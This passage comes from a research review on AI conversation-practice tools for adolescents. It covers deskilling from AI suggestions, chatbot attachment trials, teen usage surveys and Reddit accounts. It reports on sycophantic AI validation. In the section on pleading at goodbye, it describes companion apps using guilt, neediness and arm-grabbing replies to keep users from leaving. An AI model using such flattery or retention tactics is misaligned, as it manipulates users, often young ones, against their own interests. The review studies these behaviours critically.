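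NeuroWise and *NeuroBridge* (2025) instead train non-autistic people to understand autistic communication. But some autistic people may want to learn the majority's conventions, and research cited in *NeuroBridge* found that autistic workers valued AI advice for its neutrality and privacy. A coach could serve both aims by telling Dana how a particular listener might take her message, without calling one style correct. None of these studies measured how a coach scores autistic adolescents.

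### When the suggestions disappear

Accurate help can still leave a learner worse off if it does the work for her. The clearest evidence comes from a mathematics experiment with roughly 1,000 high school students, reported in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam after they lost access.

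*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics and reading. In its reading experiment, with 168 participants, those who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems after it was removed. They also skipped more, which suggests they had become less willing to persist as well as less able to solve the problems.

For social skills, there is good evidence that AI suggestions help while people have access to them. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) studied 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online support platform. All received brief training in empathy, and half could also ask an AI to improve their replies as they wrote. The replies from the group with AI help were 19.6% more empathetic on average than those from the group without it. This comparison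 does not show how the volunteers would have written once the help was gone.

*IMBUE* (2024) came closer to testing this. Adults rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI character, with or without feedback as they went. Feedback improved their skill (d = 0.59) and confidence (d = 0.57) in that conversation. Only the improvement in skill carried over to a new, harder situation without feedback.

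No study appears to have shown that learners get worse at real conversations after an AI stops suggesting replies. The closest sign is that some adults using the imitation of Instagram went back to private messages after losing their checklist. The risk is plausible for Dana because finding the words is a large part of the skill. If the coach always supplies her next sentence, she only practises choosing between sentences, and she will have to come up with her own when she talks to Ms Harris.

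*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) suggests why people may accept such help anyway. Participants wrote letters or reflections about gratitude, and co-writing with AI improved their mood more than a less intrusive form of assistance did. But those who relied more on its suggestions felt less in control of their writing. The reliance may not have caused this feeling, because people who already felt unsure may have relied on the AI more.

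Practice inflated confidence in CARE, but participants in Rehearsal, who had just argued with a real person, judged themselves more harshly. A short conversation with a teacher or classmate may therefore correct Dana's view of herself better than another score from the coach.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Designers can have experts write the scoring criteria. Kumar and colleagues' results support criteria that describe visible behaviour, such as "asks what Leo understood", over broad ones such as "shows understanding". Specific criteria make scores more consistent, although consistent scores can still reward the wrong behaviour. For Dana's tool, the experts should include teachers and teenagers from different backgrounds.

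Another approach is to train the coach on experts' comments, as CARE's designers did. In their trial, 76% of participants found the feedback constructive and helpful, but there was no comparison with a coach that lacked this training, so we don't know how much the experts' comments added. The training also limited what the coach could recognise. In the later graduate class, Louie and colleagues found that 15 of 25 students wanted more varied criteria, because the coach kept returning to basic listening skills when they were trying something more advanced.

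CARE also withholds feedback until the learner has sent her reply. This prevents her from copying her next line from the feedback and lets her see how the character reacts to her own words. The reasoning is sound, but no trial described here compared feedback given before a reply with feedback given after it while keeping everything else the same.

The graduate class also asked students to compare their reply with the AI's and revise it. Students who reviewed a reply without seeing an AI alternative kept their original wording in five of ten cases, much more often than those who saw one. However, students completed written reflections on particular lines after only 16 of 88 sessions, and on the whole conversation after only one of 48. Schools that use reflection to prevent overreliance on AI may have to set aside lesson time for it.

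*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their work to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. Young adults interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) wanted coaching that is reduced as they improve, which one compared to taking "the training wheels off". Their preference fits Bandura's advice to reduce help gradually, but it is not evidence that this kind of coaching works.

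Warnings look less promising. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a paper by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues whose title reports that warning labels changed how people saw sycophantic AI but did not reduce its influence. Changing the model's replies may do more. The prompting method in *Narration-of-Thought* structures a model's ethical reasoning before it answers. On the ten social questions, it reduced validation from 80% to 30%, the same rate as for people. That is a difference of only five replies, and nobody checked whether users then behaved any better.

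## Experiments on attachment and dependence

A flattering AI coach can mislead an adolescent in a single conversation. Attachment would take longer to develop, because it requires repeated use. Researchers have studied it by asking people to talk to a chatbot every day for two to four weeks, or by varying how friendly the chatbot was and comparing people's reactions. Most participants were adults, and most outcomes come from questionnaires.

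People who choose to use a chatbot heavily may differ from lighter users in ways unrelated to the chatbot, just as the Amazon managers who chose when to practise may have differed from one another. Some results of a four-week trial of ChatGPT came from random assignment, and others from how much participants chose to use it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups:

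- **Mode:** text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- **Conversation:** anything the person liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set non-personal topic (such as how historical events shaped technology).

Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life). The table shows how the groups differed at the end, after adjusting for their starting scores and time spent with ChatGPT.

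| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. People who heard a warm voice or discussed personal matters became slightly less dependent than those in the comparison groups, which is the opposite of what critics of companion chatbots would expect.

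The adjustment for time makes the results for voice doubtful. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so the mode affected how long they talked. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. Keener users also tended to be more dependent, so the comparison makes text look worse. Without the adjustment, the advantage of voice would be smaller and might disappear.

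Across all nine groups, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

### Why heavy use does not show cause

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. This result sounds most like a warning for Dana, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. They set only a minimum of five minutes, and daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

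Talking to a chatbot for half an hour a day may well keep people from their friends. It is also possible that people talk to a chatbot more because their friends are away, or that a break-up makes someone both lonelier and more talkative. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but not for what happened to them later. If a participant's friends dropped her in the second week, she would become lonelier and probably use the chatbot more, and in the data she would look like someone whom ChatGPT had made lonely. To find out which came first, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

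People in the trial who had used companion chatbots before, who trusted ChatGPT more or who saw it as a friend were also more dependent at the end. A school could use these signs to decide whom to keep an eye on, but they don't show that trust or previous use caused the dependence.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. This fits relational displacement, and a year of data is stronger evidence than a month. However, the users chose how much to chat, and nearly two thirds did not answer the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for those who dropped out, but it cannot show what actually happened to them.

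### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults, with an average age of 34, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with a questionnaire about friendships, family relationships and belonging. They also gave similar answers about whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Its results are good evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but they do not rule out a small one.

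After one and two weeks, however, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game players did (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). If a chatbot satisfied people's need for company, this wish should have weakened. Perhaps chatting reminded people of the company they lacked. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week, so it is hard to conclude much from it.

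Guingrich and Graziano focused mainly on anthropomorphism. People who wanted more company at the start of the study later attributed more feelings, awareness and intentions to Replika. People who attributed more of these qualities to the chatbot also reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as human, which makes their conversations with it affect their relationships.

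The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because the study randomly assigned who got Replika, not who saw it as human. Word-game players who attributed a mind to their games also reported larger social effects, although the link was weaker (0.33), so some people may give high ratings to everything. People who anthropomorphised Replika more also said it had been more helpful, but anthropomorphism was not linked to their scores on the social health questionnaire.

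Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked both groups whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 (62%) had kept playing word games and 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. At the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing and six were still using Replika. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought out a companion.

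People who choose to use an AI companion may react very differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research in which existing Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. The two findings are compatible if most people lose interest and a minority becomes strongly attached. Students required to use a practice tool in class are more like the trial participants, while a teenager who finds a simulated Leo on a companion app at night may be more like the Replika users.

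### A chatbot or another student

A practice tool could also replace a conversation that would have helped more. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of this question led by Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student there. The participants were 296 first-semester students, the closest in age to adolescents among the repeated-use trials.

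Every day for two weeks, one group of students chatted with Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had built to be an ideal supportive friend. A second group texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. Only the students who texted each other were less lonely afterwards, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

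Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal. This fits an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which adults spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot or a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. De Freitas, one of the researchers, says that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, but that the benefit did not build up over a week of daily use. So a chatbot may help someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely in the long term.

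Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else. This supports the objection that an AI character has no needs, but the trial did not test this explanation because it did not vary whether students could give support.

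The result has other possible explanations. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could also introduce someone to other people on campus. Li (2025) therefore calls the result "initial evidence" in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

The researchers warn that more isolated people might benefit more from a chatbot than students do. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports on a study in which Chinese college students with severe loneliness were less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika. For most schools, though, the trial with Sam suggests that pairing students up is a cheap alternative to test alongside any AI character. Dana could rehearse her complaint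 with a classmate who plays Ms Harris, and help the classmate in turn.

### Making the same chatbot friendlier

None of these trials shows which features of a chatbot cause attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested friendliness directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and expressed interest in the relationship.

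They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the five versions. Each person had conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional subjects or about British politics. The outcomes below are on scales from 0 to 100 and compare the warm versions with the cold ones:

| Outcome | Difference for warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
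| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be due to chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it between conversations | +2.7 |

Warmth therefore increased attachment without making the chatbot more useful. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose in both groups and rose faster with the warm versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also see in dependence. However, feeling sad about the end of a daily routine is much milder than emotional dependence, and a six-point difference is modest.

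Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions of the AI produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. A designer who avoids only gushing characters could therefore still create one with the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already on the warm side of the scale.

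These results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who found slightly less dependence with an engaging voice. But voice and text differ in many ways besides warmth, and the adjustment for time made that comparison harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues varied the friendliness of a single model by degrees, so their trial is better evidence of what friendliness does.

The trial also shows that affection alone can raise attachment. This is half of the experiment that could show whether realism and affection can be separated. Nobody has yet run the other half, in which the character resists or gives in.

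People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, a much larger difference than warmth made. In the ChatGPT trial, assigning people personal topics slightly lowered dependence, but the comparison group could talk about anything, including their problems. Dana's quarrel with Leo is an emotional subject, so practising it might lead her to rely on the tool more than practising an invented dispute would, even if the tool's tone is neutral.

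### What 11- to 15-year-olds preferred

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied children closer to Dana's age. They recruited 284 US children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Each child and parent read, in random order, two short conversations in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In one conversation, the chatbot talks like a friend. It says that it cares, that it is proud of the student and that "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, the chatbot points out that AI has no feelings, explains that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident, and suggests that the student calmly tell the others how it felt. Both students decide to speak to their group the next day.

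| Preferred chatbot | Children | Parents, choosing for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plainly artificial | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 31 children who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. If we include them, about 60% chose the friend-like one. Children also found it more human and more trustworthy. The largest difference was in emotional closeness, which they rated 3.62 out of 5 for the friend-like chatbot and 2.83 for the other.

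The friend-like chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the other 3.88. This gap was wider than the one for trust, but only the trust gap was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two chatbots about equally helpful, which would mean that a designer could remove the friendly language without making the chatbot less helpful. The ratings only partly support this conclusion, and some children may well have found plain advice less helpful.

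Parents reported worse family relationships for children who preferred the friend-like chatbot than for those who preferred the plain one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety. They had worse relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally. The groups did not differ reliably in depressive symptoms.

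The researchers describe these children as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which may be too strong. On average, their anxiety was close to the national norm. The roughly 35 children who preferred the plain chatbot were the unusual group, because they were much less anxious than most. The study also cannot show whether difficulties at home draw children to friendly chatbots. More than half of the children had already used a companion app, which could have affected both their relationships and their taste in chatbots.

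The biggest limit is that the children only read the conversations. Reading how a chatbot comforts another student is different from being comforted by one after a bad day, and nobody measured whether any child became attached. In the adult trial, people's enjoyment of a warm chatbot faded while their sadness at leaving it grew, which suggests that first impressions can be misleading about both.

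In a practice tool, this preference matters most for the coach. If a school lets students choose between a warm coach and a plain one, most will probably choose the warm one, including many of the students with the least support at home.

### Knowing it is a machine

Giving a chatbot a plain manner will not stop children from treating it as a person. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 to find features that encouraged anthropomorphism. The most common, found in 19 studies, was a human-like persona, such as a 12-year-old character with low vision and his own backstory. A practice tool needs such a persona because its users practise with a particular character, such as Leo.

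Other features were supportive companionship, help that adapted to the child, and even non-human characters. Children attributed feelings to trees, penguins and an emu when these answered sensibly. When a chatbot fell silent, some children said it was tired, hungry or scared. Replacing Ms Harris's portrait with a cartoon robot would therefore probably achieve little.

In eight of the studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask about its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and regard it as protective, because the child can play along without forgetting what the chatbot is. But their review does not test whether children who held both views were less dependent.

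The review also reports that romantic attachment and deliberate abuse of chatbots appeared only among adolescents. Both findings come from a single study, so they are weak evidence about age. Most of the 35 studies lasted one session or a few short ones, and they concentrated on children aged 6 to 12. They show a good deal about how children react in the moment but very little about whether a bond lasts.

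### Pleading when the user says goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder to leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations with each app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used a tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included saying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something still to come and describing the character grabbing the user's arm.

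The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, did none of this in 200 goodbyes, so chatbots built for company don't inevitably plead with users to stay. On the apps with many characters, some of the pleading may come from the roles, since a possessive boyfriend may be behaving as someone wrote him, but users still face it when they try to leave.

The 37% is also a share of goodbyes, not of all conversations. In records from three chatbots, including Flourish, users said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

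To test whether such replies keep people in the conversation, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults, with an average age of 42, chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
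| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a friendly goodbye did, but the most effective added less than a minute and a half. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message. In three quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely, as if the chatbot could take offence.

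De Freitas later argued that pleading works by making users feel responsible for a companion in distress, and that adolescents may be especially susceptible. The experiment does not support the first claim, because guilt explained none of the extra time and people stayed for the shortest time after the neediest reply. Guilt might matter more after months with the same companion, but no participants had that history, and none were adolescents.

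### A 20-minute session with a fixed end

No trial in this section tested a practice session with a fixed end, so any conclusion about Dana's 20 minutes with Ms Harris is an inference from studies of something else.

People in the Replika trial chatted for more than three hours on average over three weeks, and their loneliness and social health did not differ reliably from those of people who played word games. One practice session, or even four, involves much less chatting. If Dana practises once and then talks to the real Ms Harris, these trials give little reason to expect her to become attached.

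A time limit may not protect a student who comes back every day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, conversations lasted only 5 to 10 minutes, but people still grew sadder about ending them, especially with the warm versions of the AI. The evidence for leaving out affection is therefore better than the evidence for a timer. A tool can do both, and it can also end the practice for good once the student has had the conversation she was preparing for.

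Designers should probably worry more about attachment to the coach than to Ms Harris or Leo. Those characters change with the scenario and don't have to be pleasant. The coach returns in every scene, knows what Dana finds difficult and is always on her side. In the Lilo study, one girl wanted to talk to the mentor, and did not ask for the quarrelling classmates, after a real argument with a friend.

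Researchers should test the last message separately, since a single sentence changed how long adults stayed. At the end of a session, the software could randomly show each student a plain goodbye, a suggestion to speak to the real person by Thursday, or an invitation to come back and tell the coach how it went. Researchers would then count how many students had the real conversation within a week and how many reopened the tool. The invitation might help some students follow through, but designers should remove it if it brings more students back to the coach without leading more of them to have the real conversation.

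## What young people report: surveys and their own accounts

The people in those trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, but most teenagers who rehearse conversations with AI choose to do so themselves, without a set scenario or anyone watching. Evidence about them comes mainly from surveys and their own online posts. These can show what young people do and how they feel about it, but they are weak evidence that a later conversation with a real person went better, because no researcher observed it.

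### How many young people use chatbots

The surveys described here all come from the United States, and Common Sense Media ran three of them. It asked about AI companions in spring 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025) and about AI of any kind in March 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026). In October 2026, its Youth AI Safety Institute published figures on free-time use in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

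NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots Join Social Media In Teens' Digital Lives* describes one by the Pew Research Center. Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026) surveyed students on eight school campuses for *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*.

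| Survey | Who answered | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, nationally representative | 72% had used an AI companion at least once |
| Myers and colleagues, late 2025 | 2,458 students aged 11–18 | About three quarters had used an AI chatbot |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | 86% use or interact with AI |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, published October 2026 | 1,211 children aged 9–17, nationally representative | 65% had used AI in their free time |
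| JED Foundation, reported by NPR in October 2026 | 5,500 students aged 9–17 | 90% had used an AI chatbot |
| Pew Research Center, reported by MediaPost | Teenagers aged 13–17 | Nearly two thirds use a chatbot, more than a quarter daily |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. For example, the 86% includes using AI for homework, while the 65% covers only free time. The 72% may be slightly too high. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports a point made by Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, that some teenagers may have counted any chatbot as a companion. The questionnaire did define the term clearly, however.

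Many children start before 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. In the October figures, 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. But only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests many may see AI as a tool or have mixed feelings about using it.

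In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 40% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had practised conversations or social skills with AI, which is about a third of all children that age. More users turned to AI for entertainment (89%) and schoolwork (85%), *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?* (Hews, 2026) reports. The survey company invited children through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census AI Use by Tweens and Teens 2026*, 2026). Some may have answered with a parent nearby and left out uses that embarrassed them.

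### Help, harm and distress

In the survey by Myers and colleagues, 65% of students believed that AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. These figures are not a sound basis for comparing how many teenagers AI helps with how many it harms. A student whose friend used AI to finish a chemistry assignment could answer that AI had helped, so the 65% is weak evidence about social skills. The 9% may also leave out harms that students do not notice. In the flattery experiments, for example, adults preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

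The wording of a question also makes a large difference to the results. Among the same students, 49.5% reported using AI for social and emotional support, but only 21% had shared mental health concerns with it and about 13% had used it to improve their mental health. Students in grades 6 to 8, who are usually 11 to 13, used it for social and emotional support more often than older students. About half of the eligible students did not take part, and their experiences may differ.

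The JED Foundation found that students who used AI when emotionally distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI contributes to these problems or whether distressed students are more likely to turn to it. Some of that history may date from before the students first used a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary data from other research suggest that the influence goes both ways.

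Young people under stress may use AI for reassurance rather than practice. Arjun Sharda, 15, told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" Dana could similarly ask her coach ten times whether Ms Harris will be angry and still not know what to say to her.

Chatbots appeal to some teenagers partly because they feel safer than people. AccuTrain's *Teens Turn to AI Believing It’s Less Risky* (2026) highlights a survey, covered by the news site The 74, about teenagers who find AI less risky than opening up to people. That safety may help an anxious teenager start practising, but it also means she practises without the risk she has to face with people.

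### Do practised skills carry over?

In the 2025 companion survey, roughly two in five companion users said they had applied skills they practised with companions to their real lives, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA). Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, call this promising but give the figure as 39% of teenagers. If the 39% applies only to companion users, as CSBA says, the share of all teenagers is about 28%.

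Even that looks high. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes romance, friendship, emotional support and role-play as well as conversation practice. So either most of these teenagers gained a skill they could use or, as seems more likely, some respondents counted skills they had never deliberately practised.

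If Dana answers yes, she might mean that she stayed calm with Ms Harris, that she used a sentence from the chat, or only that she felt more prepared. She cannot know how she would have done without practice, and nobody asks Ms Harris whether the complaint was clear and fair. Adults in the Lend an Ear experiment were also poor judges of their own conversations.

The survey therefore shows only that many teenagers believe their skills carried over. That belief could still matter because, if Bandura was right, a teenager who thinks she can handle a conversation is more likely to start one.

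A more useful survey would ask young people what they practised on a single occasion, whom they then talked to, and whether they would have had that conversation anyway. Researchers could also ask the person they talked to, such as a teacher or friend, about the conversation. They would then know whether it took place and what the other person thought of it, but they still could not be sure that practice made the difference.

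### Accounts of rehearsal on Reddit

Posts can describe particular occasions, which most surveys leave out. For the largest study of such posts, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They then narrowed them down in several steps:

1. Software searched for words and phrases linked to subjects such as attachment, overuse and loneliness.
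2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written.
3. The same model selected passages from these posts, and software discarded any that did not match the original word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.
4. Software grouped similar quotations into topics. Two of the researchers reviewed the topics, kept 53 and sorted them into seven themes.

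| Theme | Posts |
|---|---|
| Moral, social and academic costs, such as guilt, stigma and neglected schoolwork | 1,730 |
| AI as emotional support that is always available | 1,553 |
| Emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and well-being | 844 |
| Characters that fall back on romantic, sexual or gender stereotypes | 801 |
| Role-play that affects identity, memory and emotions | 664 |
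| Company decisions that affect attached users, such as updates and subscriptions | 584 |
| Adolescents' vulnerability and their reactions to restrictions | 401 |

A post could count towards several themes, and the themes are broader than their labels suggest. The largest includes posts about using AI for schoolwork and evading AI-writing detectors, which may have nothing to do with attachment to a character. Thirty-eight percent of the quotations did not fit any topic.

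None of the 53 topics is specifically about rehearsal, so the study does not measure how common it is. But some users described it clearly. One said that practising romantic conversations with a character had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. A third, who used Replika, worked out what they did and did not want from a relationship. The researchers paraphrased these accounts to protect their writers.

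The story about the crush is the clearest report of practice carrying over into real life, because the writer mentioned a real conversation that came after it. The writer did not say how the crush reacted, and we can't tell from the story whether the writer would have spoken up without the practice.

Habits from role-play could also carry over when users did not want them to. One user noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved, and another worried about becoming too much like those characters. These accounts are no weaker as evidence than the one about the crush, so anyone who accepts that rehearsal made one teenager braver should also take seriously the possibility that role-play changed another in ways they disliked.

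### Guilt and grief over an artificial character

Some users felt responsible for a character even though they knew it was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality.

Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such feelings to *perceived reciprocity*, the sense that a relationship goes both ways. They argue that this sense arises because the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, seems to remember their past conversations, and has a consistent personality with apparent feelings. Users can feel this without believing that the software is conscious, just as people cry at films without believing that the events are real.

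Memory seems to be especially important in long relationships. Users wrote biographies for their characters, reminded them of things they had forgotten, and copied old conversations into new accounts. One said that the same character on another service would not feel like the companion they had known. Another sometimes could not tell whether they remembered an event from a chat or from ordinary life. Maintaining a character may strengthen the user's attachment, because the user has built much of their shared past.

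This explanation is plausible, but the posts are not enough to test it, because nobody compared users whose characters remembered them with users whose characters did not. The researchers do not claim that reciprocity alone causes dependence.

If they are right, a practice tool needs only some of these features, because Leo can respond to Dana and stay in character without remembering her a week later.

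### Signs of addiction and attempts to stop

Some of the same researchers had earlier looked more closely at one app, Character.AI, in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). They searched the app's Reddit community for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", and analysed 318 posts from January 2023 to April 2025 by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. One researcher checked the posts for six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction.

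| Sign | Most common form in the posts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with one's own wishes or duties | Frustration at being unable to stop | 18.9% |
| Salience, when the app dominates a person's life | Attachment to characters | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal, or distress when use stops | Anger or sadness about updates | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Returning after quitting | 4.7% |
| Tolerance, or needing more over time | Casual use that became serious | 4.1% |
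| Using the app to change one's mood | Comfort when stressed or sad | 4.1% |

These shares are surprisingly low, given that the researchers found the posts by searching for words like "addict". Some of the signs are also debatable, since many people get angry when an app they like changes, and only five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting. The table therefore does not show that these teenagers were clinically addicted.

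Some of the individual accounts are still serious. One teenager skipped classes to use the app, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. In 40 posts, users said they put Character.AI ahead of things like schoolwork, friends or looking after themselves. In 24, they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated.

Many had tried to stop using the app. Some deleted it and reinstalled it repeatedly, often when they felt low, and 36 posts asked Reddit users for advice on quitting. In 40 posts, users described realising what they were losing by using the app. One quit after spending a summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romantic relationship. Others lost interest because the company's filters made the characters dull, including one who gave up when the app started blocking hugs.

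In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less once they had more contact with people, for example after making friends or starting a relationship. This complicates the displacement argument, because some heavy use may fill a gap in a teenager's social life instead of creating one. But the posts cannot show how often this happens, and a teenager who has stopped answering friends' messages may have fewer chances to build such contact.

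### Comfort, play and copies of real people

Posts about quitting give little idea of what users enjoy. Blake and colleagues looked for evidence of what they enjoy on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions, half of them from people who gave their age as 13 to 17. They also studied 148 posts by users under 18, mostly from December 2024 to March 2025, before the company restricted open-ended chats for minors.

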